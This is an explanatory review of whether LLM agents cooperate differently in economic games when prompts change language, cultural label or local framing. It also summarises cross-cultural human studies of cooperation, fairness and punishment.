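# Does a language model's cooperation change with the language and cultural framing of the prompt?

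## Cooperation games and the ways a prompt can carry culture

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. Companies and researchers now use LLMs as agents: they give the model a role and a situation, and the model makes the decisions. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) lists recommendation systems, negotiation tools and multi-agent assistants among the places where LLM agents already act for users. In many of these decisions, an agent can either do what is best for its own side or give up some of its own benefit to make the group as a whole better off.

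For decades, economists have had people play small games for real money, and have found that people from different societies share, cooperate and punish differently. It is an open question whether LLM agents also play the same game differently when the prompt is in another language, names a nationality, or describes a local setting.

Suppose two people use the same model to settle a shared bill with a business partner, one writing in Vietnamese and the other in French. Because the model's output depends on the text it is given, one user may get a more generous or more stubborn agent than the other. If the Vietnamese agent gives way more easily, its user gets a worse deal, and neither user could notice this from their own conversations. The worry has some basis. Han and colleagues ran five commercial models in five languages and found that the most cooperative language differed from model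 to model. They do not attribute this to culture, for reasons that depend on how the games work and what a change of prompt changes.

### Four games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry defines the game by the order of four payoffs. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff T, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. Two cooperators get the reward R each, and two defectors get the punishment payoff P each. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, since T beats R and P beats S, yet both players prefer R to P. ("Punishment" here is only the name of a payoff. Nobody pays to inflict it.)

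Han and colleagues use a version in which players receive penalties and should try to keep them low. Two cooperators take a penalty of 2 each, and two defectors take 6 each. If only one player defects, the defector takes no penalty and the cooperator takes 10. The relevant measure is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a player takes the action that helps the group but leaves that player worse off.

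The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, including free riders, who put in nothing. Contributing is the cooperative act. Bartoš and Levely (2023), in *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies*, note that with two players the game reduces to a prisoner's dilemma. For example, suppose two players receive 20 tokens each and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6. Each player earns 32 if both contribute everything and 20 if neither contributes. If only one contributes everything, the free rider earns 36 and the contributor earns 16. These payoffs follow the order required for a prisoner's dilemma.

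In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a sum of money to a responder, who knows the size of the sum. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If not, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so a selfish proposer would offer the smallest amount possible. People rarely play this way. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues report in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective* that the most common offer among students is half, the average offer is between 40 and 45%, and responders refuse offers of 20% about half the time. Refusing such a low offer costs the responder money and costs the proposer more, so researchers read it as punishment for an unfair offer.

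In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other cannot refuse the split. Among students, the most common gift is then nothing, and the average falls to between 20 and 30% of the sum. In the ultimatum game, a proposer may offer half out of a sense of fairness or because a low offer is likely to be rejected. The dictator game removes the second motive, so economists treat the gift as a measure of altruism, though Bartoš and Levely add that a wish to follow a social norm may also play a part. When an LLM agent offers half in the ultimatum game, the offer may likewise reflect either fairness or the risk of rejection.

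### A public goods game in numbers

Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used one set of rules in 16 cities, and researchers have since given those rules to language models. Four players receive 20 tokens each. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so a player earns

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (total in the pot).

A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it. If the player puts it in the pot, it returns 0.4 to each of the four players, or 1.6 in total. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pot holds 60 tokens and each player receives 24 from it. The three contributors end with 24, while the free rider, who also kept 20 tokens, ends with 44.

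Herrmann and colleagues also ran a version with a second stage. After seeing what the others contributed, each player could spend up to 10 tokens on reducing the earnings of any other player, and each token spent removed 3 tokens from the target. Players never learned who punished them. If each of the three contributors spends 3 tokens on punishing the free rider, the free rider loses 27 tokens and falls from 44 to 17, which is less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing like the rest. Each contributor falls from 24 to 21.

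Suppose instead that the free rider spends 3 tokens to punish one of the contributors. That contributor's earnings fall from 24 tokens to 15, which is less than anyone earns in a group where nobody contributes. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment, which means paying to reduce the earnings of someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher.

| Course of the round | Each contributor earns | Free rider earns | Group total |
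|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | none present | 128 |
| Nobody contributes | none present | 20 | 80 |
| Three contribute, one free rides | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| The three each spend 3 tokens on the free rider | 21 | 17 | 80 |
| The free rider spends 3 tokens on one contributor | 15 for the target, 24 for the other two | 41 | 104 |

The last column shows that when the contributors punish, the group ends the round with 80 tokens, the same as if nobody had contributed. Punishment destroys wealth in the current round and can only make up for that loss later, by making people contribute more. A player who punishes a free rider pays for a benefit that the whole group shares, so Bartoš and Levely describe such punishment as a public good in its own right. Whether a high rate of punishment reflects well or badly on an agent therefore depends on whom it punishes.

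### How an LLM agent plays

A language model has to play the whole game through text. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that follows the usual procedure and that Han and colleagues later extended. The researcher first fills in a configuration file with the payoffs, the number of rounds, the model and the languages. A separate template holds the fixed text of the instructions, with one version for each language. Before each round, the program inserts the payoffs and the record of earlier rounds into the template and sends the result to the model. When the model replies, the program picks out its choice, works out the payoffs and adds both moves to the record, which supplies the agent's information about its partner's past behaviour.

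*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) prints the prompts for a public goods game that also uses 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. The prompts contain the rules, the contributions of the agent and the other three players in earlier rounds, the agent's earnings, and an instruction to give a whole number after the word "ANSWER". A prompt may also include a persona. In Han and colleagues' experiment, every agent received one line, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", in the language of the prompt, and no agent learned its partner's persona.

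The way a program extracts answers from a model's replies can bias a result. When Han and colleagues' program could not read a reply, it requested a new one up to two more times, then recorded a defection if none was readable. If a model wrote unreadable replies more often in Arabic than in English, this rule alone would make it look less cooperative in Arabic. Han and colleagues limited this bias by requiring that these default defections make up no more than 2% of any collection run. In Teo's punishment game, the program counted an unreadable reply as a decision to punish nobody, so the true level of punishment may be higher than reported.

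A model can also give different answers to the same prompt by chance, so researchers run each condition many times. Han and colleagues played 40 games for every combination of model, language and payoff size, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. Counting decisions overstates the sample size, because two agents who play ten rounds together react to each other, and their twenty decisions are far from independent. The proper unit is the dyad, one pair of agents playing one game, which Han and colleagues used to compute their main margins of error.

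Economists pay human subjects so that a generous choice costs them real money, but an LLM agent's game tokens are only numbers in a prompt, whatever the experiment's design. The agent's cooperation rate describes how it responds to a given text and does not, without further evidence, show a stable preference.

### Language, label and local framing

Culture can enter a prompt in three ways, and experiments do not always separate them. Starting from an English version of the public goods game above, a researcher can change the prompt language by translating the instructions into Vietnamese and leaving everything else alone. The researcher can also keep the English text and add a cultural label, such as "You are from Vietnam". The third way is local framing, such as turning the shared pot into a fund that village households use to repair their irrigation canal, with the same payoffs. Combining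 these, for instance by writing in Vietnamese to an agent with a Brazilian label, is the best way to find out which of them affects cooperation.

Each change can bring in something unrelated to culture, and with translation the risk is in the wording. Buscemi and colleagues translated their templates by machine and had native speakers edit them, but Han and colleagues still found that the Arabic and Chinese versions present the payoffs as penalties and then set the goal of maximising a reward. A model that took this literally would be playing a different game. Han and colleagues kept the templates to stay comparable with the earlier work, and they treat the five languages as five different stimuli. Their design therefore cannot isolate a language effect in the strict sense, meaning the difference in play between two prompt languages with all else equal. Fieldworkers routinely check for this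 kind of fault with back-translation, in which a second translator puts the text back into the original language so that the researchers can compare it with the original.

A model may also cooperate differently in a language because it understands that language poorly. Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, report that agents that play well in languages with plentiful training text may fail to coordinate on avoiding penalties in languages with little. That looks more like poor comprehension than a different custom of cooperation. Bartoš and Levely recommend testing whether human subjects understand the game before they play, and the same advice applies to models.

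Field researchers have also framed games in local terms. One experimenter in Kenya, for example, presented a trust game to Maasai players in terms of *osotua*, their word for a gift-giving relationship. It is hard to change the story without changing anything else. Buscemi and colleagues retold the prisoner's dilemma as a story about plane-crash survivors who decide whether to hunt together, but they also replaced the numerical payoffs with consequences such as starvation, so the stakes changed along with the setting. The models, all from 2024 or early 2025, still identified the game as a prisoner's dilemma when asked. Teo kept the payoff rules identical in neutral, cooperative and competitive versions of the public goods game, but the competitive version also tells players to maximise their own earnings. Any difference in cooperation could therefore come from that goal rather than from the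 setting.

### Shifting and matching

Much of the discussion conflates two questions: whether an agent's play changes at all when the language, label or setting changes, and whether it shifts towards what people in the corresponding society do. Experiments with models alone can answer the first question, but the second also requires results from people who played the same game under the same rules.

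Whether a model's contributions change with the prompt's language is a separate question from whether they match human contributions. Suppose, as an invented example, that people in society A contribute 12 of their 20 tokens on average and people in society B contribute 6. A model that contributes 10 tokens in A's language and 13 in B's shifts in the wrong direction. A model that contributes 12 in both languages matches A but does not shift. A model that contributes 16 in A's language and 10 in B's reproduces the human difference of 6 tokens, but contributes 4 more than people do in each society.

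Models' cooperation also shifts for reasons that should not matter. Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff in their prisoner's dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 up to 1,000. By standard theory this doesn't change the game, just as a price is the same in cents or dollars. Yet the cooperation rate of one model, Grok 4.20, ranged from 27% to 91% across the scales, and all five models moved by more than chance would explain. At the two smallest scales, all five also cooperated more when given a "selfish" persona than a "cooperative" one. If a change of units can shift cooperation this much, a difference between French and Vietnamese prompts is weak evidence of a cultural effect. The persona results also suggest that an agent with a cultural label may not move in the direction the label suggests.

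Matching is harder to establish, partly because players can have similar averages but behave differently. Teo compared the Qwen 2.5 family of open models, at six sizes, with students who had played the public goods game in St. Gallen. The students' contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every size, by between 0.13 and 0.24. Such opposite trends may well cross, and comparing the averages at that point would suggest that the players behave alike. A convincing match has to include how contributions change over the game and how much they vary between players, as well as the mean.

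It also has to specify which people the model should match, because different societies can share a language. The cities in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment include Boston, Nottingham and Melbourne, so even within that one experiment an English prompt has three possible benchmarks. An Arabic prompt has two, Muscat and Riyadh. A cultural label names the population, but when only the prompt's language changes, the researcher has to choose the benchmark and should do so before looking at the model's play.

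## How human societies differ in cooperation, fairness and punishment

In ultimatum game experiments in the 1990s, proposers in Pittsburgh, Tokyo, Ljubljana and Yogyakarta offered between 40 and 50% of the sum on average, which suggested that people played much the same way everywhere. But nearly all of these players were university students. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich then ran the game with the Machiguenga, who hunt, fish and grow manioc in the Peruvian Amazon. Machiguenga families produce most of what they need themselves and hardly ever deal with strangers.

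Henrich (2000), in *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?*, reports that 21 Machiguenga proposers in the ultimatum game offered 26% on average, and most often only 15%. Ten of the offers were below 20%, yet responders refused only one of them. To check whether the procedure had caused these results, Henrich repeated the game with 15 pairs of graduate students in Los Angeles, using the same script and test questions and a stake again worth about 2.3 days' pay. The students offered 48% on average.

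Interviews after the game suggest that the two groups had different expectations. Machiguenga responders seemed to think they were unlucky not to be chosen as proposers, and several said they would accept any amount. Players in Los Angeles said they would refuse unfair offers, usually meaning less than 25%. Players heard the rules in Spanish and Machiguenga in Peru and in English in Los Angeles, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of language from that of upbringing.

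### Fifteen small-scale societies

The Machiguenga result could have been a fluke, so Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists had 564 pairs of people play the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. Mean offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum, among the Machiguenga and the Quichua of Ecuador, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

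Responders differed just as much. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, although nearly half were 30% of the stake or less. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, refused 24% of all offers and 9 of the 21 offers that were 20% or less. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders refused offers above half about as often as offers below half.

To explain the differences in offers, the researchers ranked the societies on two scales. The first, market integration, combined how often people buy and sell with the size of their settlements and the complexity of their political life. The second was how much people's livelihood depends on cooperating with others outside the close family. Lamalera ranks highest on the second because whaling takes large crews, while the Machiguenga rank near the bottom. Together the two rankings account for 47% of the variance in mean offers between societies.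 The rankings are subjective, since the fieldworkers made them by standing in a line and changing places until everyone agreed on the order. Henrich and colleagues also say they cannot tell which way the causation runs.

Barrett and Haley, in *Economic Game Behavior Among the Shuar*, point out that the Aché of Paraguay and the Achuar of Ecuador made nearly even offers despite having little to do with markets. Everyday cooperation may explain the offers of the Aché, who share their meat equally among households, but not those of the Achuar, who rank near the bottom in both market involvement and everyday cooperation. The Quichua, who live and intermarry with the Achuar, also rank near the bottom in both, yet Quichua proposers offered 25% and Achuar proposers 43%. The experimenter had paired players from the two groups at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same risk of refusal.

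Sex, age, schooling and wealth did not consistently predict what a person offered, and the person's society accounted for only about 12% of the variance in individual offers. Markets and everyday cooperation explain about half of the differences between societies, which are small compared with the differences between individuals.

In several places, people seem to have treated the game like a familiar practice. The Orma of Kenya recognised the public goods game as a *harambee*, a collection that households make for a road or a school, and contributed 58% on average. Among the Au and Gnau, accepting a large gift puts the receiver in debt to the giver, which may be why responders refused generous offers. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

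Societies also differed in how contributions to the public goods games were distributed, which averages don't show. Students at the University of Michigan contributed 43% of their money on average, but 33% of them gave nothing and 26% gave everything. The Tsimane contributed 54% on average, which is within the usual range for students, but fewer than 7% of them chose either extreme.

### Paying to punish

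Responders in these games had mostly reacted to the one offer they received, so the results could not show whether people would refuse a low offer in a society where nobody makes one. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) therefore asked responders to decide on every possible offer before they heard the real one. The team tested 1,762 adults in 15 populations, some of them new, and added a game in which a bystander can punish.

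In this third-party punishment game, one player divides a sum with a second player, who has no say. A third player receives a separate amount, half as large, and can spend some of it to punish the first player, but gains nothing by doing so. If the sum is $100 and the first player keeps $90, the third player can pay $10 out of $50 to reduce that $90 to $60.

In every population, people punished more often as the division became less equal, but how often they punished varied widely. In five populations, fewer than 15% of responders would refuse an offer of 10%, while in four others more than 60% would. About 28% of the Tsimane and the Hadza paid to punish a player who gave nothing to the second player, compared with over 90% of the Gusii and Maragoli in Kenya. Populations that punished more also gave more in the dictator game. Some responders in 6 of the 14 populations outside the university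 also refused offers of more than half, so such refusals were not unique to New Guinea.

Differences between populations accounted for 34% of the variance in the lowest offer a responder would accept, and for 38% in the third-party game. Both figures are about three times the 12% that the earlier project found for offers. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different methods and studied mostly different societies, but it suggests that societies differ more in how they punish than in how much they share.

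### Markets, religion and community size

In the same round of fieldwork, the researchers used a better measure of market integration, the percentage of its calories that a household buys. This ranged from 0% among the Hadza to 100% in Accra and rural Missouri. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010) reports that offers rose by 2 to 3.4 percentage points for every 20 points of market integration, depending on the game. In the dictator game, where mean offers ran from 26 to 47%, market integration accounted for 52% of the variance between the 15 population means. The Au, again an exception, made fairly high offers although they bought only 1% of their calories.

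Followers of Islam or Christianity offered 6 to 10 points more than other people in the dictator and ultimatum games. This result is much weaker, because only about a tenth of the participants followed a local religion or none, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for continent. The researchers call any conclusion about religion tentative.

Willingness to punish low offers instead rose with community size. The statistical model predicts that most people in a community of 50 would accept any offer in the ultimatum game, whereas people in a community of 5,000 would most often demand an even split. Henrich and colleagues suggest that gossip and reputation discourage bad behavior in small communities, while large ones need their members to punish strangers. Even with all these factors included, the model explained only 8 to 14% of the variance in individual offers.

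### The 16-city experiment

People in small-scale societies differ in schooling, income and much else. Herrmann and colleagues instead looked for similar people in different places. They recruited 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, all about the same age, mostly middle-class and usually strangers to each other. Each group of four played ten rounds of the public goods game without punishment and ten with it.

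The table gives the mean contribution in each city, out of 20 tokens, with cities ordered from least to most antisocial punishment.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
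| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

Students in Muscat contributed twice as much as students in Melbourne when players could not punish each other, but less when they could. The range of contributions across cities was also wider when players could punish, at 12.3 tokens compared with 6.6.

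Students in every city punished people who contributed less than they did, and the severity differed only slightly between cities. Antisocial punishment, which means punishing people who contributed at least as much as the punisher, differed greatly. It was rare in Boston, but in some cities it was as harsh as the punishment of people who contributed less. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions in the punishment game (a rank correlation of −0.90, where −1 would be a perfect inverse order).

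One likely reason is that players in different cities responded differently to punishment. In most cities, players punished for a low contribution gave more in the next round. In cities with much antisocial punishment, this response was weak or absent, perhaps because contributing more did little to protect players from being punished. But cause and effect are hard to separate here too, because cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions in the first round, before any punishment. Something the students brought with them may have caused both the low contributions and the antisocial punishment.

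Herrmann and colleagues compared students' punishment behavior with two national indicators. The first, norms of civic cooperation, comes from a survey that asks people how far tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging can be justified. The second rates the rule of law, including the quality of the police and courts. Students from countries with stronger civic norms punished low contributors more and showed less antisocial punishment. A stronger rule of law also went with less antisocial punishment, but had no clear relation to the punishment of low contributors. The researchers conclude that good courts and informal punishment complement each other.

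The evidence for this link is weaker than it looks. The analysis of antisocial punishment covers nearly 20,000 decisions, but the cities are in only 15 countries, so each national indicator can take at most 15 different values. The researchers adjusted for the influence that the four players in a group have on each other, but not for similarities between students from the same country. Antisocial punishment also correlates with several other national measures, including individualism, and there are too few countries to tell which of these matters.

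### Who punishes cooperators, and why

Herrmann and colleagues thought revenge was the most likely motive for antisocial punishment, in which people pay to punish someone who has just helped the group. Players didn't know who had punished them, but they could guess that it was a high contributor. Across all the cities, those who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next.

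*Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021), a reanalysis of the same data, casts doubt on the revenge theory. Of the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, only Samara and Seoul show a statistically significant link between receiving punishment and punishing antisocially in the next round. In the paper's new experiment with 192 students in Haifa, some stayed in the same group throughout, while others never met the same player twice and so could not take revenge. Players punished cooperators about equally in both treatments. This counts against the revenge theory, but the second treatment had only five independent sessions, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

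The reanalysis instead sorts players by whom they punished. In Boston, 41% never punished, 45% punished only people who contributed less than they did, 4% punished only people who contributed more, and 10% punished both groups. In Athens, 55% punished both groups and only 10% punished just the lower contributors. Many of the players who punished cooperators may therefore have been treating their own contribution as the norm and punishing anyone who departed from it.

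Herrmann and colleagues classify punishment as antisocial by comparing the target's contribution with the punisher's. If a student who contributes 3 tokens punishes another who contributes 4, the punishment counts as antisocial, although both gave very little. Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, therefore looked at the target's contribution alone. In 14 of the 16 cities, players who contributed more received less punishment. In the other two, Riyadh and Muscat, the target's contribution made no significant difference. Andrews also found that in many cities players who gave little were as likely to punish as players who gave a lot, and that players who gave nothing punished each other more than they punished full contributors.

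The differences between cities remain, but these results change how to interpret them. Students in Athens spread their punishment widely rather than singling out generous contributors, so it gave low contributors less reason to change.

Much of the benefit of punishment may also come from the threat of it. In the pooled data, players who never punished and players who punished only lower contributors raised their own contributions sharply in the first round of the punishment game, before anyone had been punished. This increase was larger than their total increase over the remaining rounds.

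### How much does cooperation itself vary?

Each of these experiments covers 15 or 16 places. In *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, Spadaro and colleagues (2022) combined 1,506 studies of strangers playing public goods games and similar dilemmas in 70 societies. They preregistered 17 hypotheses about what might cause societies to differ in cooperation, including the rule of law, religion, trust and collectivism. After adjusting for ten features of the studies, they found very little variation between societies, and neither the proposed causes nor cultural groupings explained it. They conclude that earlier research may have exaggerated the differences between modern societies.

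Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, came to the opposite conclusion. They presented the same simple decision to nationally representative samples totalling more than 50,000 people in 125 countries. Each person was matched with a stranger from the same country and chose whether to cooperate at a cost. Worldwide, 69% cooperated, but national rates ranged from 28% to 92%, a wider spread than chance would produce. Cooperation was higher in countries with better institutions and in richer countries (its correlation with the logarithm of income per person was 0.62).

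Andre and colleagues attribute the difference to the studies available to the meta-analysis. About 85% of these studies tested mostly students, and 80% took place in Western countries. They also varied in group size, payment, and whether players could talk or punish. Such a collection could easily hide real differences. The measure used by Andre and colleagues also has a weakness, because the money went to a climate charity when both players cooperated. A country's low figure may therefore partly reflect its people's views on climate action or charities, although the researchers report that their measure agrees well with other experimental measures of cooperation and with behaviour such as blood donation.

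In a third large project, reported in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano and colleagues (2021) had about 18,000 people play a prisoner's dilemma online. People favoured their compatriots to a similar degree everywhere, but countries differed in how much people cooperated with strangers in general.

The meta-analysis conflicts less with the older experiments than it seems to. It covers dilemmas in which people choose whether to cooperate, not the offers and refusals of the ultimatum game, where Henrich's teams found their widest differences. In the 16 cities, much of the variation appeared only once players could punish. Adding punishment changed contributions by between −0.7 and +9.2 tokens, depending on the city, and a statistical adjustment for the average effect of punishment would miss this variation. The evidence for large differences between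 societies is therefore strong for punishment and for bargaining in small-scale societies. For cooperation without punishment, the evidence is weak among students and comes mainly from the two recent surveys for whole populations.

The causes of these differences remain uncertain. Andre and colleagues found that cooperation correlates with trust, civic values, the rule of law, loose kinship ties, low rates of infectious disease and ancient migration routes, but they do not try to say which of these causes cooperation or which matters most. *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* reports that a society's emphasis on tolerance predicts cooperation better than its emphasis on unselfishness. Because many national indicators are correlated with each other, a match between a model's play and any one of them would be weak evidence that the model has learned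 how a society cooperates.

### Using these results as a human benchmark

The 16-city experiment is well suited to testing LLM agents because its game runs over many rounds and *Data from: Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter, 2017) provides the individual decisions. Researchers can therefore compare individual decisions as well as averages. For other games, *The Cooperation Databank* indexes 2,636 studies, published up to 2017, from 78 societies.

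However, the people in the benchmark are undergraduates. The 2006 punishment study excluded its own American students from the comparison between societies because behaviour in these games keeps changing until people reach their mid-twenties. There is no particular reason to expect an agent told that it is Greek to play like a student in Athens, so a prompt that describes a student in Athens would be a fairer test.

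A single city may also represent its country badly. Contributions in Zurich and St. Gallen, the two Swiss cities in the 16-city data, differ by less than a token in either version of the game, but both groups were students in the same part of a small country. Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill (2011), in *Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City*, played the dictator game with randomly chosen residents of two neighbourhoods in Newcastle upon Tyne, one affluent and one deprived. Residents gave away close to half of the money in the affluent neighbourhood and close to a tenth in the deprived one. That gap of about 40 percentage points is nearly twice the range between the 15 population means in the 2010 study, whose populations ranged from Hadza foragers to wage workers in Accra. The procedures differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the Newcastle results make it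 hard to speak of a single British level of generosity.

Small-scale societies also vary internally. In the ultimatum game, Hadza in the largest camp offered 40%, while those in the smaller camps offered 27%, although people move freely between camps. Among the Tsimane, a person's village was the best predictor of their offer. Some samples are also very small. The figure for the Kazakhs of Mongolia comes from ten pairs, so a model that missed it by several points might still be playing as other Kazakhs would.

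These data can therefore support a narrow comparison between a model and a particular group of people who played under the same rules. They can also test whether a model reproduces a pattern across several groups. For example, punishment had a large effect in Boston and none in Muscat. This is harder than matching one average, because a model that contributed about 18 tokens in every language would be close to the students in Boston and Copenhagen but far from those in Athens and Riyadh.

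## How language and local framing change human play

Students in Athens and Boston differ in much more than language, so comparing cities cannot show what language alone does. A cleaner test is to randomly assign bilingual people to play the same game in one of two languages. This is similar to translating a model's prompt without changing the game.

Clist and Verschoor (2017), in *Multilingualism and Public Goods Provision*, did this with 218 adults in Nakaloke, a rural part of eastern Uganda. People there use two languages in public: Lugisu, the language of the local Gisu people, and Luganda, a national language. Interviewers had checked that every player spoke both fluently. Each player was paired with an anonymous partner and received 20 tokens, worth a little over two days' farm wages. Players could put tokens into a shared pot, which the experimenters increased by half and split equally,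 so each token contributed returned 0.75 tokens to each player.

Players contributed an average of 13.33 tokens in Luganda, about 29% more than the 10.35 in Lugisu. Just over 40% of players contributed all their tokens in Luganda, compared with around 20% in Lugisu. Nearly all of the difference came from people with ties to Gisu culture.

| Players | Mean contribution in Luganda | Mean contribution in Lugisu |
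|---|---|---|
| Father is Gisu | 15.35 | 10.04 |
| Father is not Gisu | 11.56 | 10.63 |
| Speak mainly Lugisu at home | 15.94 | 9.14 |
| Speak mainly another language at home | 12.33 | 10.99 |

Clist and Verschoor had expected higher contributions in Luganda because of Gisu history. Land is scarce, and relatives often fight over it. In the early twentieth century, the British used a general from the Ganda, who speak Luganda, to subdue the Gisu, and whole groups suffered for one person's offence. Ethnographers describe the Gisu as prizing self-reliance among themselves but showing goodwill to outsiders. The Gisu speak Lugisu at home as well as in public, so it may bring self-reliance to mind, while Luganda recalls dealings with outsiders.

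### Three explanations and what they predict

That account is one version of the norms explanation, in which a language reminds people of the norms of the settings where they use it. In the partner explanation, people instead use the language to guess who the other player is and how that person will act.

The difficulty explanation is that using a weaker language changes how people think, whatever culture the language belongs to. Reading or listening in it takes effort, and its words carry less emotion, so people may deliberate more and feel less. Psychologists call the resulting changes in behaviour the foreign language effect. The best evidence comes from moral dilemmas. *Foreign-language effects in cross-cultural behavioral research* (Stibbard-Hawkes, Abarbanell and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 111 studies in which bilinguals were 1.6 times more likely to sacrifice one person to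 save several when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. It also cites an experiment by Urbig and colleagues in which people contributed less to a public good in a foreign language.

Researchers can also test each explanation's predictions on a model. A model has no native language, but researchers can use its score on comprehension questions in each language as a proxy for fluency.

| Explanation | Prediction for people | Corresponding test for a model |
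|---|---|---|
| Norms | Only people who know the culture change their play, and the direction depends on the culture | Check whether play shifts in the direction of the human difference, even when every version describes the same partner |
| Partner | Players expect something different from their partner, and the effect shrinks once they know who the partner is | Ask the model to predict the partner's move, then state the partner's nationality in every version |
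| Difficulty | Any weaker language shifts play in the same direction, and more so for less fluent speakers | Check whether the shift grows as comprehension scores fall, whatever the culture |

### Weighing the language experiments

The Ugandan results are hard to reconcile with the difficulty explanation. People who spoke mainly Lugisu at home gave far more in Luganda, when the difficulty of a foreign language should have made them give less. Players also understood the game well, as 214 of the 218 answered all three test questions correctly.

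The idea that language changed what players expected from their partner also has little support. Clist and Verschoor told players that their partner came at random from the same area, where about 90% of people understand both languages, so the choice of language revealed almost nothing about the partner. They also had one player in each pair send one of two fixed messages, proposing either that both give everything or that both keep their money. Among players without Gisu ties, those who received the cooperative message gave 42 to 46% more than those who received the other. Among players with Gisu ties, the difference was only 4 to 19%. Clist and Verschoor infer that language changed what Gisu players thought they should do, not what they expected from their partner.

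This inference rests on only 109 people who received a message, divided into small groups. There is also no direct evidence for the norms explanation. A later thesis on Ugandan bilinguals, *Bilingualism, Hypothetical Norms & Misperceptions*, also randomly assigned the language of a public goods game, and has a chapter on why norms and expectations do not predict contributions.

The Ugandan experiment has two other limits. First, everyone in a session heard the same language, and there were only eight sessions, two a day for four days. The language comparison therefore uses very few groups, although the statistical analysis allows for this. Second, the experimenters greeted players with the customary welcome in the language of the session, whereas a model would receive only a translated script.

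Dutch speakers playing a prisoner's dilemma in English provide some further support for the norms explanation. Akkermans, Harzing and van Witteloostuijn (2010), in *Cultural accommodation and language priming*, tested 358 Dutch students and found that those with earlier exposure to an English-speaking culture were less cooperative when they played in English. The researchers, who regard these cultures as more assertive and more focused on performance, had predicted that a foreign language would be an especially strong cue for people who had lived where it is spoken. The difficulty explanation predicts a weaker effect for these people, because they should find English easier. But the researchers could not assign exposure at random, and students who go abroad may differ from those who stay at home.

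A follow-up, *Cooperating or competing in three languages*, added a second foreign language. It had 422 Flemish speakers play a game in Dutch, English or French, each setting prices for one of two competing firms. If culture drives the effect, people should cooperate less in English than in French, because the researchers group both French and Belgium with the more cooperative cultures of Latin Europe. Play in Dutch differed from play in both foreign languages, which suggests that using a foreign language matters in itself. The difference depended on gender.

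Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues tested the effect of language outside Europe and the classroom, among the Hadza of Tanzania. Nearly all Hadza speak Kiswahili as well as their own language, Hadzane, and many learned Kiswahili from neighbours. A coin flip decided which language each of the 129 participants heard. In a dictator game, players divided ten cups of maize between themselves and another Hadza camp, and gave away 3.2 cups on average. After adjustment for gender and camp, they gave only 0.08 cups more in Hadzane than in Kiswahili. The 90% interval runs from 0.53 cups less to 0.65 cups more, so a small effect remains possible, but one as large as the Ugandan effect, 15% of the money at stake, looks unlikely in this game.

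Language did affect the Hadza's answers to other questions. They were about 6 percentage points more likely to sacrifice one person to save five in Kiswahili, as the foreign language effect predicts. But they also rated everyday dangers as more worrying in Kiswahili and bet slightly less on a favourable coin flip, although the evidence on betting is weak. Most earlier studies found that a foreign language makes people more willing to take risks, so the difficulty of using one cannot by itself explain the opposite result here. Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues suggest that the Hadza associate Kiswahili with traders, officials, schools and missionaries, and so with situations that call for caution. They also note that the two translations may differ in meaning.

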